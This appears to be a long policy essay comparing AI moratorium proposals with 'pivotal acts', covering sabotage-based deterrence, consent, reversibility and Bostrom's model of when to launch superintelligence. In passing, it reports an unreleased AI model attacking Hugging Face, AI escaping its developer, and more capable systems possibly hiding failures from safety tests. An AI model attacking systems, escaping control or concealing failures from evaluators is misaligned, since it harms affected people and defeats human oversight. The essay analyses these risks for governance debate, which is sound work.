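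The gap also depends on the kind of attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test of offensive cyber tasks, in which the open model Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. The test used 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, and Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest levels. Defenders may therefore have more than seven months to prepare for the most difficult attacks. They cannot rely on the model's safeguards, because Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with offensive work.

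The buffer gives no protection against attackers who do not need an open model, such as a state with its own model or a thief who steals a closed one. An AI that escapes from its developer can attack before anybody outside knows what it can do. The research model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so Hugging Face had no buffer. Toner says that her argument concerns misuse by people and that she is much less confident about adapting to AI that acts against us.

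### Threats that are hard to prepare for

Attackers often have an advantage that better tools do not remove. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls it the "many-to-one" problem, because a defender must secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one. In the best row for four months, 200 systems are exposed. If each has a 1% chance of being breached, the chance that at least one is breached is about 87%. Defenders can still limit what an intruder can reach from a breached system, so one successful attack need not mean a disaster.

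Biology has a similar imbalance. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, points out in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* that a virus copies itself, while people must manufacture and distribute every dose of vaccine. Many specialists hope technology can change this. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* describes OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense as an explicit attempt at defensive acceleration in biology. It also argues that people widely misunderstand the balance between attack and defence.

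PauseAI's more basic objection is that a superintelligence might invent weapons nobody has thought of, and nobody can prepare for those. This is a strong objection to relying on defences after superintelligence arrives, but a much weaker one for the years before, when the likely attacks use software flaws and known diseases. Filters and repaired software would also help against some unforeseen attacks.

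### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Defences of this kind do little about a state determined to build superintelligence first. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from trying, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project through covert cyberattacks or perhaps strikes on its data centres. The three think the leading powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

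MAIM is a later intervention that needs no treaty and no advanced AI. Each state watches its rivals and acts if it sees a bid for dominance, but it has to decide for itself what counts as one. The draft treaty, by contrast, sets limits in FLOP and requires an attacker to publish its reasons. Under MAIM, a government might mistake a large commercial project for a military one, or learn of a real military project too late. The threat of intervention also gives states a reason to hide their data centres. MAIM deters states from seeking power over others, but it does nothing to prevent an accident in a project that rivals consider harmless.

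Experts disagree about how likely such attacks are. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and other researchers at the low end. Some scholars doubt that AI could give any state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way in every field indefinitely. The state would have to prevent its rivals from retaliating with disastrous force, including nuclear weapons, and for that several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. But believing that the advantage is coming is enough for a rival to consider attacking, even at some risk of nuclear war.

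### Patell and Guest on showing restraint

To make that attack less tempting, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. Promises alone are weak because AI might make the country so powerful that penalties for breaking them, which would hurt today, no longer matter. Its leaders may also change, or change their minds once dominance is within reach.

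Spending money to prove good intentions would not work either. A country that plans to crush its rivals gains even more from avoiding an early attack than a peaceful country does, so it would be willing to spend as much and wait. The penalty has to fall only on a country that breaks its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. But a government may refuse to hand over enough chips to make a difference, and a country with overwhelming weapons might take them back.

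Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. More speculatively, engineers might build "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. None of these measures is secure on its own. Developers cannot yet make models refuse requests reliably, and a model that helped only with ordinary science might still contribute to new weapons. Some measures could backfire, since rivals might take new rules for secret AI weapons as a sign that such weapons are on the way.

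The approach looks more useful when rivals are unsure that America will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a rival would attack if it saw more than an 8% chance that America would crush it. It thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that America would be the one to get it, and a 40% chance that America would then use it to crush the rival. Multiplied together, these give 10%, so the rival attacks. If restraint halves the last figure, the total falls to 5% and the rival does not attack. But a rival certain that America will gain the advantage starts at 40%, and still attacks if restraint halves that to 20%. The figures are illustrative, but Patell and Guest make the same argument in general terms, that restraint is hard to prove to a rival certain of American dominance and more feasible when the rival is unsure.

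Restraint addresses only the fear of what the United States would do with a powerful AI it controlled. A government that shares Yudkowsky's view would expect the AI to escape that control and kill everyone, whatever the United States intended, so that government would still have a reason to sabotage the project.

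## Whether a principled line separates the two

The 2023 letter and the destruction of the world's AI chips differ in when they happen, who acts, on what authority, by what means, whether they depend on new AI, and how reversible they are. Any of these six differences might explain why someone could support the letter and condemn the destruction, so proposals that mix the features are a better test of where the line falls. A line is wrong if it groups a lawful treaty with the chip-destroying nanomachines, or an attack on a rival's computers with the letter.

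The table describes seven cases, and its row for Critch's AI immune system assumes that many institutions build it. If one institution imposed it on everyone, that row would look much more like the one for chip destruction.

| Case | Date | Actor | Authority | Means | Needs AI not yet built | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Now | All laboratories, or governments | Consent or national law | A halt to the largest training runs | No | Yes |
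| Draft treaty | Limits at once, strikes later | Many states | Members' consent; none from outsiders | Prohibition, then force | No | Limits, if the council agrees; strikes, no |
| A company's own training pause | Now, or at a trigger | One company | Control of its own models | Restraint | No | Yes |
| Chip destruction by an AI company | Later | One company | None | Force | Yes | Partly, if the factories survive |
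| "AI immune system" | Built gradually, used later | Many states and companies | Law in participating countries; none elsewhere | Secure software, then force against machines | Probably, to recognise rogue AI | Emitters, yes; ruined equipment, no |
| Early access for defenders | Before a model's release | A developer and chosen defenders | Consent | Information and repairs | No | Access, yes; what defenders learn, no |
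| Threatened sabotage by a state | Threat now, attack later | One state | None over the target | Threats, then force | No | Threat, yes; damage, sometimes |

### Now or later

Supporters of an immediate halt can argue for acting early because, as Scher and colleagues point out, a halt would have to be more intrusive if it came after somebody had trained a dangerous system. But the date alone doesn't separate the two approaches. A treaty with the same terms, signed by the same governments ten years from now, would still be a treaty. And if a laboratory broke into its rivals' computers tomorrow and wiped their models, it would be halting AI development now, yet few supporters of the letter would call that a moratorium.

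Date also fails to separate the two kinds of plan, because both have effects now and later. A moratorium depends on later enforcement. In the draft treaty's eighth year, its training limit would restrain a member government only if that government still expected inspectors to find a secret training run and other members to respond.

An intention to act later can change what rivals do now. Critch predicted that a company planning to shut down its competitors would frighten them into racing. One reader of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* doubted this, arguing that a company's aligned AGI would talk its owners into a unilateral act if it was a good idea and out of one if it was a bad idea. The company's earlier attitude would therefore hardly matter, and rivals could work this out in advance. But a rival would still have reason to hurry if it doubted that the AGI would be aligned or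 that its owners would listen to it.

The threat of sabotage may restrain AI development before anyone acts on it, and if it worked perfectly, nobody would ever carry it out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which countries threaten each other's AI projects and so all keep development low, without international cooperation. Patell and Guest mention the opposite danger, that governments afraid of American dominance might develop AI more recklessly to keep pace.

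Whether a threat slows its targets or speeds them up probably depends on whether stopping would keep them safe. A state that abandons its bid for superintelligence removes its rivals' main reason to sabotage it. But a laboratory that stops training would still lose its chips if a competitor destroyed all GPUs, so it may decide that the best way to protect itself is to build superintelligence first.

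The military terms "preventive" and "preemptive" do not distinguish pausing now from intervening later. Patell and Guest call an attack on the United States "preventive" if its purpose is to keep the country from acquiring powerful AI. Scher and colleagues write that superintelligence "demands preemptive action", by which they mean their treaty. Both the attack and the treaty would come before the dangerous system exists.

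### One actor or many

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch objects less to tools for destroying hardware than to AGI companies planning to build them. Who acts matters because if several states and companies must each do part of the work, any of them can refuse, and a mistake by one may stay small. Nobody can stop a company that acts alone with overwhelming power.

Merely counting actors gives odd results, though. A company that pauses its own training and a developer that decides to show hospitals a model before releasing it both act alone. If five states separately threatened to sabotage a sixth, there would be many actors but no moratorium.

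It can also be hard to separate a company from its government. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. The US government has since made awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military AI. A foreign government whose chips had just been destroyed might not care much whether a company or the Pentagon was responsible.

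One reader of Critch's post objected on more practical grounds that people who talk about pivotal acts usually imagine a world in which most organisations do not care about the danger. Telling these people that dealing with it is the UN's job does not help if they cannot make the UN care. This may be a reason to give up on involving many actors, but it does not show that involving them makes no difference.

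The number of actors seems to matter mostly as a sign of whether the people affected have consented. A company that pauses stops only its own work, but if it destroyed everyone else's GPUs, it would stop them without their consent.

### Whether a lasting moratorium is a pivotal act

In one forum exchange, a participant argued that pivotal acts are not inherently unilateral, and that a conventional moratorium would count as one if it actually helped. The participant did not object to government backing, but worried that with the tools governments have now, a moratorium would probably end before alignment research had caught up. Limited AI systems might help it last, for example by improving computer security and the monitoring of compute.

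The other participant had been using the term for acts that need superhuman tools of enforcement, and could hardly imagine people inside a single American agency agreeing to use such tools, let alone the United States and the European Union. They expected such an act to surprise nearly everyone with influence over the world, causing chaos and a collapse of trust. This political forecast is reasonable, but it suggests that such an act would probably be unilateral, not that it must be.

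Arbital's definition favours the first participant because it refers only to effects. Arbital uses the analogy of a deck of cards, in which a Joker that permanently kept anyone from drawing an ace would be hugely significant, though not necessarily good. A permanent and effective ban on superintelligence would correspond to that Joker. Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts also includes using a limited AI to prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, "in the nice case, only temporarily".

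The main reply, which Raemon made in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, is that a delay is not a solution. But the discussion under the post allowed for a delay that gives another plan time to work. One commenter's usual example was delaying AGI by ten years and solving alignment in the meantime. The commenter expected alignment to become much easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but still too hard to solve within OpenAI's lead over the rest of the world at the time, about six months.

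The 2023 letter fails this test, since it asked for a pause of at least six months and had no plan for ending the danger. The draft treaty comes closer. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success and experts agree about which methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to continue development. They give no plan for meeting these conditions, but the treaty has no end date, so it could in principle last until they are met, though Scher and colleagues admit that this may not be practical.

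A long moratorium can therefore be a pivotal act, but nobody can tell beforehand whether it will be. Of two identical treaties with the same members and inspectors, one might collapse after three years and the other might hold for forty while researchers solve alignment. Only the second would be pivotal, even though the governments did the same thing when they signed. A reader of Critch's June post asked whether a forum comment would be a pivotal act if it shifted the discussion in a way that eventually led to safety.

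The same action can be both a moratorium and pivotal, because "moratorium" describes what people do and "pivotal" describes how much difference it makes. Defining "pivotal" by effect therefore does not separate the two. Nor can that definition be used to decide whether a government may sign a treaty or a company may attack its rivals.

### Consent and law

A better dividing line is whether those who act have the authority to do so. The laboratories in a voluntary pause would have agreed to it, and a national moratorium would be backed by law. A company is entitled to stop training its own models but not to destroy somebody else's chips. This line also rightly puts a treaty that governments sign in ten years on the same side as one they sign today.

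Critch originally wrote about "legitimate" global regulation, and a reader objected that the word combines separate complaints. In 2020, for example, a critic of a new COVID test might have said that it didn't work, that it had bad side effects, that the Food and Drug Administration hadn't approved it, or that the inventor's boss wouldn't allow it. Calling the test illegitimate would suggest all of these without establishing any. Critch agreed and changed the phrase to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors". The new wording is more useful because finding out who has consented is easier than settling what is legitimate.

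But consent does not divide every case cleanly, because only part of the draft treaty rests on it. Members accept inspections, while states outside the treaty have not agreed to let anyone bomb their data centres.

Laws can also be passed in ways that undermine consent. Critch's examples of forcible methods include using an AGI to generate mass media campaigns that shut down competitors by legal means. A legislature would have passed the resulting ban, and the courts might uphold it, but one company's AI would have influenced the voters first.

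Supporters of the treaty respond to the problem of outsiders by arguing that no option has everybody's consent. If superintelligence endangers everyone, a state that builds it imposes a risk on people elsewhere who never accepted it. An AI company could use the same argument to justify destroying its rivals' chips. An important difference of degree remains, because the company could represent only its owners and staff, while the governments in a treaty with 190 members could claim to represent most of the people in danger. That claim is weak for governments that nobody elected.

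### Prohibition or force

The best argument for drawing the line at force is that people can obey a prohibition, but obeying won't protect their chips from an attacker who intends to destroy every chip anyway. This does separate a simple training ban from the nanomachines.

Force is hard to use as the dividing line because the category is so broad. Critch calls a method forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, even if it is nonviolent. His examples include hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, and showing competitors a powerful threat before bargaining with them to shut down "or else". By this standard, the draft treaty and Yudkowsky's moratorium are also forcible, since both threaten unauthorised data centres, and a ban without force would bind only people who were willing to stop.

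The draft treaty also allows cyberattacks and military strikes as last resorts, and these look much like the threatened sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In that paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how a state might escalate against a rival's AI project, beginning with spying. Insiders could then tamper with the model or its training data, while hackers covertly disrupted the training so that the finished AI performed poorly. If this wasn't enough, the state could attack the data centre's cooling systems or a nearby power plant, and in dire circumstances it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

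The treaty adds warning. A government that knows the limits can stay below them, and after a strike it would receive published reasons for the strike and conditions for ending the attacks. The victim of covert sabotage may not even know why its model performs poorly. Warning and restraint matter a great deal, but a plan can have more or less of either.

Some pivotal acts may need no force. Arbital's list includes making people much more intelligent than anyone alive today, and a person can object to bombing data centres without objecting to that.

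### AI that does not yet exist

A pivotal act usually needs an AI powerful enough to carry it out, while a moratorium is usually meant to stop people from building one. This line reflects a real difference in how the plans can go wrong. A failed moratorium could leave the world in a bad position, perhaps with governments at war over data centres, but a misaligned AI with the power to destroy every GPU could itself cause the catastrophe the plan was meant to prevent.

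But a state could attack many of the world's large data centres next month with missiles it already owns. The attack would need no new AI, yet most people who object to the nanomachines would object to it too. A line between acts that need unbuilt AI and acts that don't would therefore group this attack and threatened sabotage with the letter.

A line based on whether a plan depends on future AI could also group a lawful treaty with a worldwide attack. In 2030, treaty inspectors might use an AI system that does not exist today to search electricity records for hidden data centres. If the system named the wrong building, people could visit it and discover the mistake. But if an AI designed a worldwide attack, its operators might not understand the plan well enough to find an error before it was too late.

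The AI immune system falls somewhere between these. Its detectors would have to recognise rogue AI, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably, but a person could review each alarm before an emitter fired. Whether a system already exists seems less important than how much people have to trust it without being able to check it.

### Whether anyone can undo it

Anyone who might be wrong about the danger has a reason to prefer reversible steps. Laboratories could have resumed training after the six-month pause the letter proposed, and a company can end its own pause at any time, but deaths from an airstrike are permanent.

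Manufacturers could replace the chips, however, if the nanomachines spared the factories and then stopped. A moratorium might do more lasting damage, because governments might keep the powers they had acquired to enforce the training ban after lifting it. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose argued that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny, which she counted as an existential risk in its own right.

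Scher and colleagues reply that the world's current path is more likely to end in tyranny. They expect that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with minimal public oversight. A halt would give governments time to prepare. Narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries would make abuse less likely. This is a strong reply to someone who expects superintelligence to arrive soon and concentrate power, but a weaker one to someone who expects many developers to have comparable AI.

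Reversibility also conflicts with the purpose of a halt, because a halt that is easier to undo is easier to break. The draft treaty leaves existing chips in place, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments dismantled the chips and their supply chain instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence, giving others much longer to intervene.

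Some irreversible steps are harmless. When a hospital repairs its software during early access to a model, nobody wants it to restore the flaws afterwards. The serious worry is permanent harm and permanent power, and both moratoriums and pivotal acts can cause either.

### The cases that divide the criteria

Threatened sabotage is the hardest case to classify. It can restrain rivals immediately and needs no new AI, which puts it with the letter. But one state makes the threat without the target's consent and must be willing to use force, which puts it with chip destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists precedents including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons work and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme. Someone judging these operations would presumably ask who attacked whom, and with what justification, before asking how early the attack came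 or what technology it used.

Enforcement of the draft treaty could look like threatened sabotage backed by more states to a government that never joined. That government would still face pressure from states it had not authorised to judge it, though it would know the limit in advance and could expect the attackers to explain themselves. These protections are worth having, but they do not mean the government has consented to enforcement.

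In a country that has chosen to install them, the AI immune system's emitters are a drastic safety measure, a little like an automatic cut-off in a factory. The same emitters become weapons if they fire at computers in a country that refused them. Dividing the work among more institutions does not change this unless the refusing country takes part.

### How the six lines compare

Consent is the dividing line that holds up best. The letter, a company's own pause and early access rely on consent, while chip destruction and threatened sabotage do not. The draft treaty and the immune system each fall partly on both sides, but the line divides them at the point where they are hardest to defend.

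The next possible dividing line is whether a plan depends on AI that hasn't been built yet. This test wrongly groups conventional attacks with a pause, because neither needs new AI, but it does identify a danger that consent can't remove. If every government agreed to let a misaligned AI destroy the world's chips, the AI would still be dangerous.

Force ranks third because nearly every serious plan includes some, though plans differ in how much they use and how soon. Reversibility is less useful because it depends on what people do with the powers they acquire. The number of actors is mostly a rough guide to consent. Date ranks last because a plan's date has very little bearing on what kind of plan it is, though it may determine whether the plan works.

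Supporters of a moratorium therefore have to concede that a lasting one may need force against people who never agreed to it, and that a successful one may meet Arbital's definition of a pivotal act. They can't reject pivotal acts simply for being drastic. Supporters of a pivotal act have to concede more. A small group would decide for everyone, probably relying on an AI it could not fully check, so the act would not just be a moratorium by other means. Critch's pivotal process avoids some of these problems, but its supporters still have to say what happens to a country that refuses.

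Kulveit objected in 2022 that the term "pivotal act" creates an artificial break in a continuous range of actions. He thought it led people to divide AI systems into strong ones that could perform such an act and weak ones that could not, and then to divide safety tools in the same way. Raemon was open to dropping the all-or-nothing idea, but pointed out that many plans that sound helpful would never get the world out of danger, even in combination. Both can be right, because whether the danger has ended may be a yes-or-no question even if the ways of ending it differ only by degree.

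The best distinction is therefore one of degree. It depends on how many of the people affected have agreed and how far the plan relies on an AI that nobody can check. The letter and the nanomachines are at opposite extremes on both, so they look like different kinds of thing. But a moratorium could lose signatories one by one, or a government could hand decisions to an AI one by one, with no obvious point at which the moratorium became a pivotal act.

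## When a pause does most good

How much good a pause does may depend heavily on when it starts, even if its members and rules stay the same. Pausing early leaves researchers with weaker AI to study, but waiting risks starting too late. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to calculate how long it is worth waiting. His earlier work did much to make human extinction a serious subject of study, so some readers were shocked that he now leans towards reaching advanced AI quickly and pausing only briefly at the end.

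### Whether to launch at all

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. It assumes that a person's risk of dying is the same every year, so their average remaining life is 1 divided by that risk. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so their yearly risk, m₀, is about 1/40. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, everyone's risk would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This new risk, m₁, is about 1/1,400, which gives an average remaining life of about 1,400 years.

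If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years if x is below 97%.

Years can also differ in quality. If each year is worth q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it, never launching is worth q₀/m₀ and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better if:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If life is equally good before and after the launch, the right-hand side is 1 − 40/1,400, the same 97%. If life after the launch were twice as good, the right-hand side would be 98.6%.

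This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, for an average of 60, the limit on extinction risk would drop from 97% to 33%. Someone who doubts that AI would soon defeat ageing therefore has much less reason to take the risk. The limit is also based only on average life expectancy, and Bostrom does not claim that a 97% risk of extinction would be acceptable.

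### How long to wait for safer AI

A third option is to launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Suppose the risk is currently p and falls at a continuous rate k. Waiting for a short time, dt, has these effects:

- People live for dt longer before the gamble.
- The risk falls by k × p × dt. Since a successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years, this adds k × p × dt/m₁ years.
- A share of people equal to m₀ × dt die before the launch. Each loses a (1 − p) chance of 1/m₁ years.

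Waiting is worthwhile while the two gains exceed the loss. Multiplying everything by m₁ and rearranging gives:

p > (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

Bostrom arrives at the same threshold in an appendix. He writes expected remaining life as a function of the launch date and finds the date at which it is highest. If the initial risk p₀ is above the threshold, the best wait is:

t = (1/k) × ln[p₀ × (k + m₀)/(m₀ − m₁)]

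The table applies this to an initial risk of 50%. A yearly fall of 10% corresponds to a k of 0.105, slightly more than 0.10 because the risk falls continuously.

| Yearly fall in risk | k | Risk at which to launch | Best wait | People alive now who die waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 69% or less | None | None |
| 10% | 0.105 | 19% | 9.4 years | 21% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 9% |

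When the risk falls by only 1% a year, an initial risk of 50% is already below the threshold for waiting, and more people would die during a pause than the extra safety would save. When the risk halves every year, researchers remove most of it in four years, and waiting longer adds little safety. The best wait is longest when the risk falls at a rate between these two, or when the initial risk is very high. If the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting 9.4 years raises the average remaining life from 700 years to about 910.

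One entry in Bostrom's table seems wrong. For risk that starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, he lists a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for an initial risk of 80%, but his formula gives about 31 years.

The results also depend on how people value their future. In the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, valuing each year 3% less than the one before raises the best wait in the 1% case from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls back to zero. Adding a typical amount of caution about gambling with one's life raises it to 4.4 years. In the case where risk halves every year, the same changes only move the best wait between 3.2 and 3.9 years. The best wait therefore varies little if safety research is fast but a great deal if it is slow, and nobody knows which is true.

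People of different ages should also want different launch dates. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and about 14 years for someone with 70 years left. Bostrom argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should set an earlier launch date, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

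### Reaching AGI fast, then pausing

Bostrom then drops the model's initial assumptions that somebody could launch AGI today and that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. He expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could study the actual system in confinement and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow again after they solved the easiest problems.

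In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about three and a half months, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that. If the initial risk is 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives.

Those 1.3 years cut the risk by almost half, as much as nearly 13 years of research at the earlier rate would. So if developers could also speed up, in Bostrom's model it would be better to skip the first five years and launch 1.3 years from now, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On his figures, the risk at launch would be about 26% instead of 20%, but people would get the benefits five years sooner.

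The advice to hurry depends on a burst of progress after AGI arrives, which Bostrom assumes but does not measure. If studying AGI itself helped no more than studying earlier systems, developers would have less reason to reach it quickly. The incidents of 2026 are mixed evidence. Developers learned from failures that their tests had missed, but a more capable system might hide its failures better.

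Bostrom also considers tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk of catastrophe. If its risk stays the same between tests, a system with a 10% risk would pass three in a row about 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk about 51% of the time, so the tests would barely distinguish the two. But a system with a 95% risk would pass all three only once in 8,000 attempts. Such tests can therefore catch a very dangerous system, but passing them does not show that a system is safe. With these tests, the best plan changes from a fixed launch date to a rule for launching or waiting based on the results, much like a conditional pause.

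The best length of a pause also depends on how dangerous the world is during it. Waiting does more harm if systems just short of AGI spread biological weapons or start wars, and would do less if medicine could slow ageing without AGI. In Bostrom's example, medicine cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for AGI with about the same risk of dying first as they now face in less than ten.

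### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Belrose and Barnett fear several of the same harms, such as research moving to less careful countries or a temporary ban becoming permanent. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. Even a call for a pause that everyone ignores can do harm, because the people who made it lose credibility if no catastrophe follows.

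Exempting national security work from a pause could be worse than not pausing at all, because it would move AI work from companies to armed forces. The work would become more secret and more focused on weapons, and the people doing it might be worse at alignment. A pause might also cause a recession that makes countries more hostile to one another.

He suggests that a pause might never end because people often put off something unpleasant when the moment comes, like a swimmer hesitating at the edge of cold water. Officials in charge of a launch could postpone it each time the date arrived. Competition would probably prevent this, but an international body with sole control over the date would have no competitors.

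Bostrom therefore says that his models do not support any particular policy by themselves. The list is a reason to design a pause carefully, but it includes no probabilities, so it cannot show that pausing is more dangerous than continuing.

### Whose interests count, and who is asked

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Bostrom's paper reaches a reckless conclusion because it counts only people now alive. He also objects that by leaving future generations for later work, Bostrom can disown that conclusion as merely the result of one moral perspective. Bostrom stated the restriction openly, including in his subtitle. But he also wrote, without that qualification, that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, and a policymaker could easily take this as his overall view.

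Häggström also points out that people alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and that many want humanity to continue after them. He guesses that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but if he is roughly right, the model optimizes for preferences that most people do not have.

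Häggström's objection about consent is harder to answer with a better calculation. He concedes that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a complete ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's people before anybody builds superintelligence. Bostrom does not discuss consent. A company that followed his advice could expose eight billion people to a 26% risk of death without asking them, and the average gain in life expectancy would not give it the authority to do so.

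Bostrom defended his approach in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he does not think that only existing people matter, but finds it useful to work out the implications of different moral positions one at a time. He also argued that governments in practice do far more for current citizens than for future generations. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone now alive ends their days happily. This distinction matters because the model counts extinction only as eight billion early deaths.

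Another reader objected that death is not the worst possible outcome, because powerful people who aligned a superintelligence to themselves could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Someone replied that rich people with superhuman machines would have no economic need for servants, but the reader thought they might still want to dominate others. Bostrom's model includes no such outcome, and adding one would favour waiting if more time made that outcome less likely.

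The model also assumes that somebody can time the pause to do the most good, though Bostrom admits that nobody has such control. He thinks technical difficulty and competition largely determine when AGI arrives, but that company leaders or officials may at least be able to choose how long to wait afterward. A wait of 1.3 years, however, is much longer than the few months that separate the leading American companies. Unless its rivals also stopped, a company that waited that long would probably no longer be the one deciding when to launch.

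### What changes when future generations count

For someone who gives full weight to future generations, the main reason to hurry is the chance that humanity dies out before it can benefit from superintelligence. Individual deaths during the wait matter much less. The formula therefore replaces the yearly mortality of 2.5% with the much smaller yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI. If that risk is h and the future is much longer than the wait, it is worth waiting until the AI risk falls to h/(h + k).

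Suppose h is 0.1% a year and the AI risk starts at 50%. If safety research reduces that risk by 10% a year, the best wait is about 38 years, compared with nine if only living people count, and the risk at launch is just under 1% instead of 19%. If research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, the best wait is about 170 years. Such slow progress would be a reason to launch immediately if only living people counted.

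The result depends heavily on dangers other than AI. Alexander estimates a more than 50% chance of death or steep decline over a century without AI, which is roughly 0.7% a year. If all of that risk were extinction risk, the best wait would be about 20 years in both cases.

Damon Binder studied the same trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks, so giving them better safety techniques might not always make extinction less likely, because they might launch sooner.

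People who care mostly about those already alive could still accept a long delay if they gave some weight to future generations. Suppose people alive today were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect later generations. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

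### Whether to save the pause for later

Bostrom's advice is a detailed version of the common view that the world should pause AI at some point but not yet. Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, responded to this view in 2026 by arguing for a pause as soon as possible. She presented her replies as unproven but at least as likely to be true as the claims they answer.

People who want to wait argue that the best time to pause is the last safe moment, when safety researchers will have the most capable AI to help them. Grace replies that nobody can stop at a precise moment, because slowing down will take time, and that AI will keep becoming more dangerous during the slowdown.

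Suppose governments need nine months to halt training after they decide to, and their estimate of when AI becomes too dangerous could be wrong by six months either way. To be sure of stopping in time, they must decide 15 months before the date they consider most likely. A treaty may take longer than nine months, because countries would have to negotiate it first, and the draft by Scher and colleagues allows four months after it takes effect just to register chips. A company can stop its own training within hours, but it may take weeks to make that decision, as OpenAI's missed warnings showed.

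The second argument for waiting is that political support is limited, and a pause of a few months now could use it up, leaving none for when a pause matters most. Grace thinks that pausing once would make it easier to pause again, because people would no longer believe it was impossible and the necessary institutions would already exist. She adds that nobody should attempt the most important action in the world for the first time when everything depends on it.

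The companies' record fits her view but is only weak evidence for it. OpenAI paused training in August 2026 and again in September, so the first pause did not make it unwilling to pause again. But a new security failure prompted the second pause, and both lasted less than three weeks. Neither pause shows how voters or governments would respond to a second long moratorium.

People who want to wait also fear that if a pause damages the economy and AI then turns out to be harmless, the public may turn against all AI safety work. Grace expects the opposite. She thinks much of the public hates AI but feels powerless to influence it, and that seeing institutions successfully control it would make people more active. Either response is possible, and which one occurs probably depends on how much the pause hurts voters. The Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition attracted about four times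 as many signatures as the 2023 letter had two years earlier, which is weak evidence that an early call doesn't destroy support. But no government pause followed the letter, so voters never experienced the effects of one.

The last argument is that current models are not dangerous enough to justify a pause now. Grace answers that some already seem somewhat dangerous, that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are, and that waiting for certainty means starting far too late. The attack on Hugging Face supports her first point, but it does not show that AI is close to permanently escaping human control, the danger most supporters of a long pause have in mind.

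One reader agreed with much of this but disagreed about the main obstacle. The reader thought the main reason people do not support a pause is that few of them expect AI to become dangerously powerful soon, and that this is changing rapidly. The reader also thought governments could get most of the benefit of Grace's machinery by building it without using it. Urgently planning how to verify a pause would let them stop AI development much faster when they needed to. The reader expected the best time to pause to be more than a year away.

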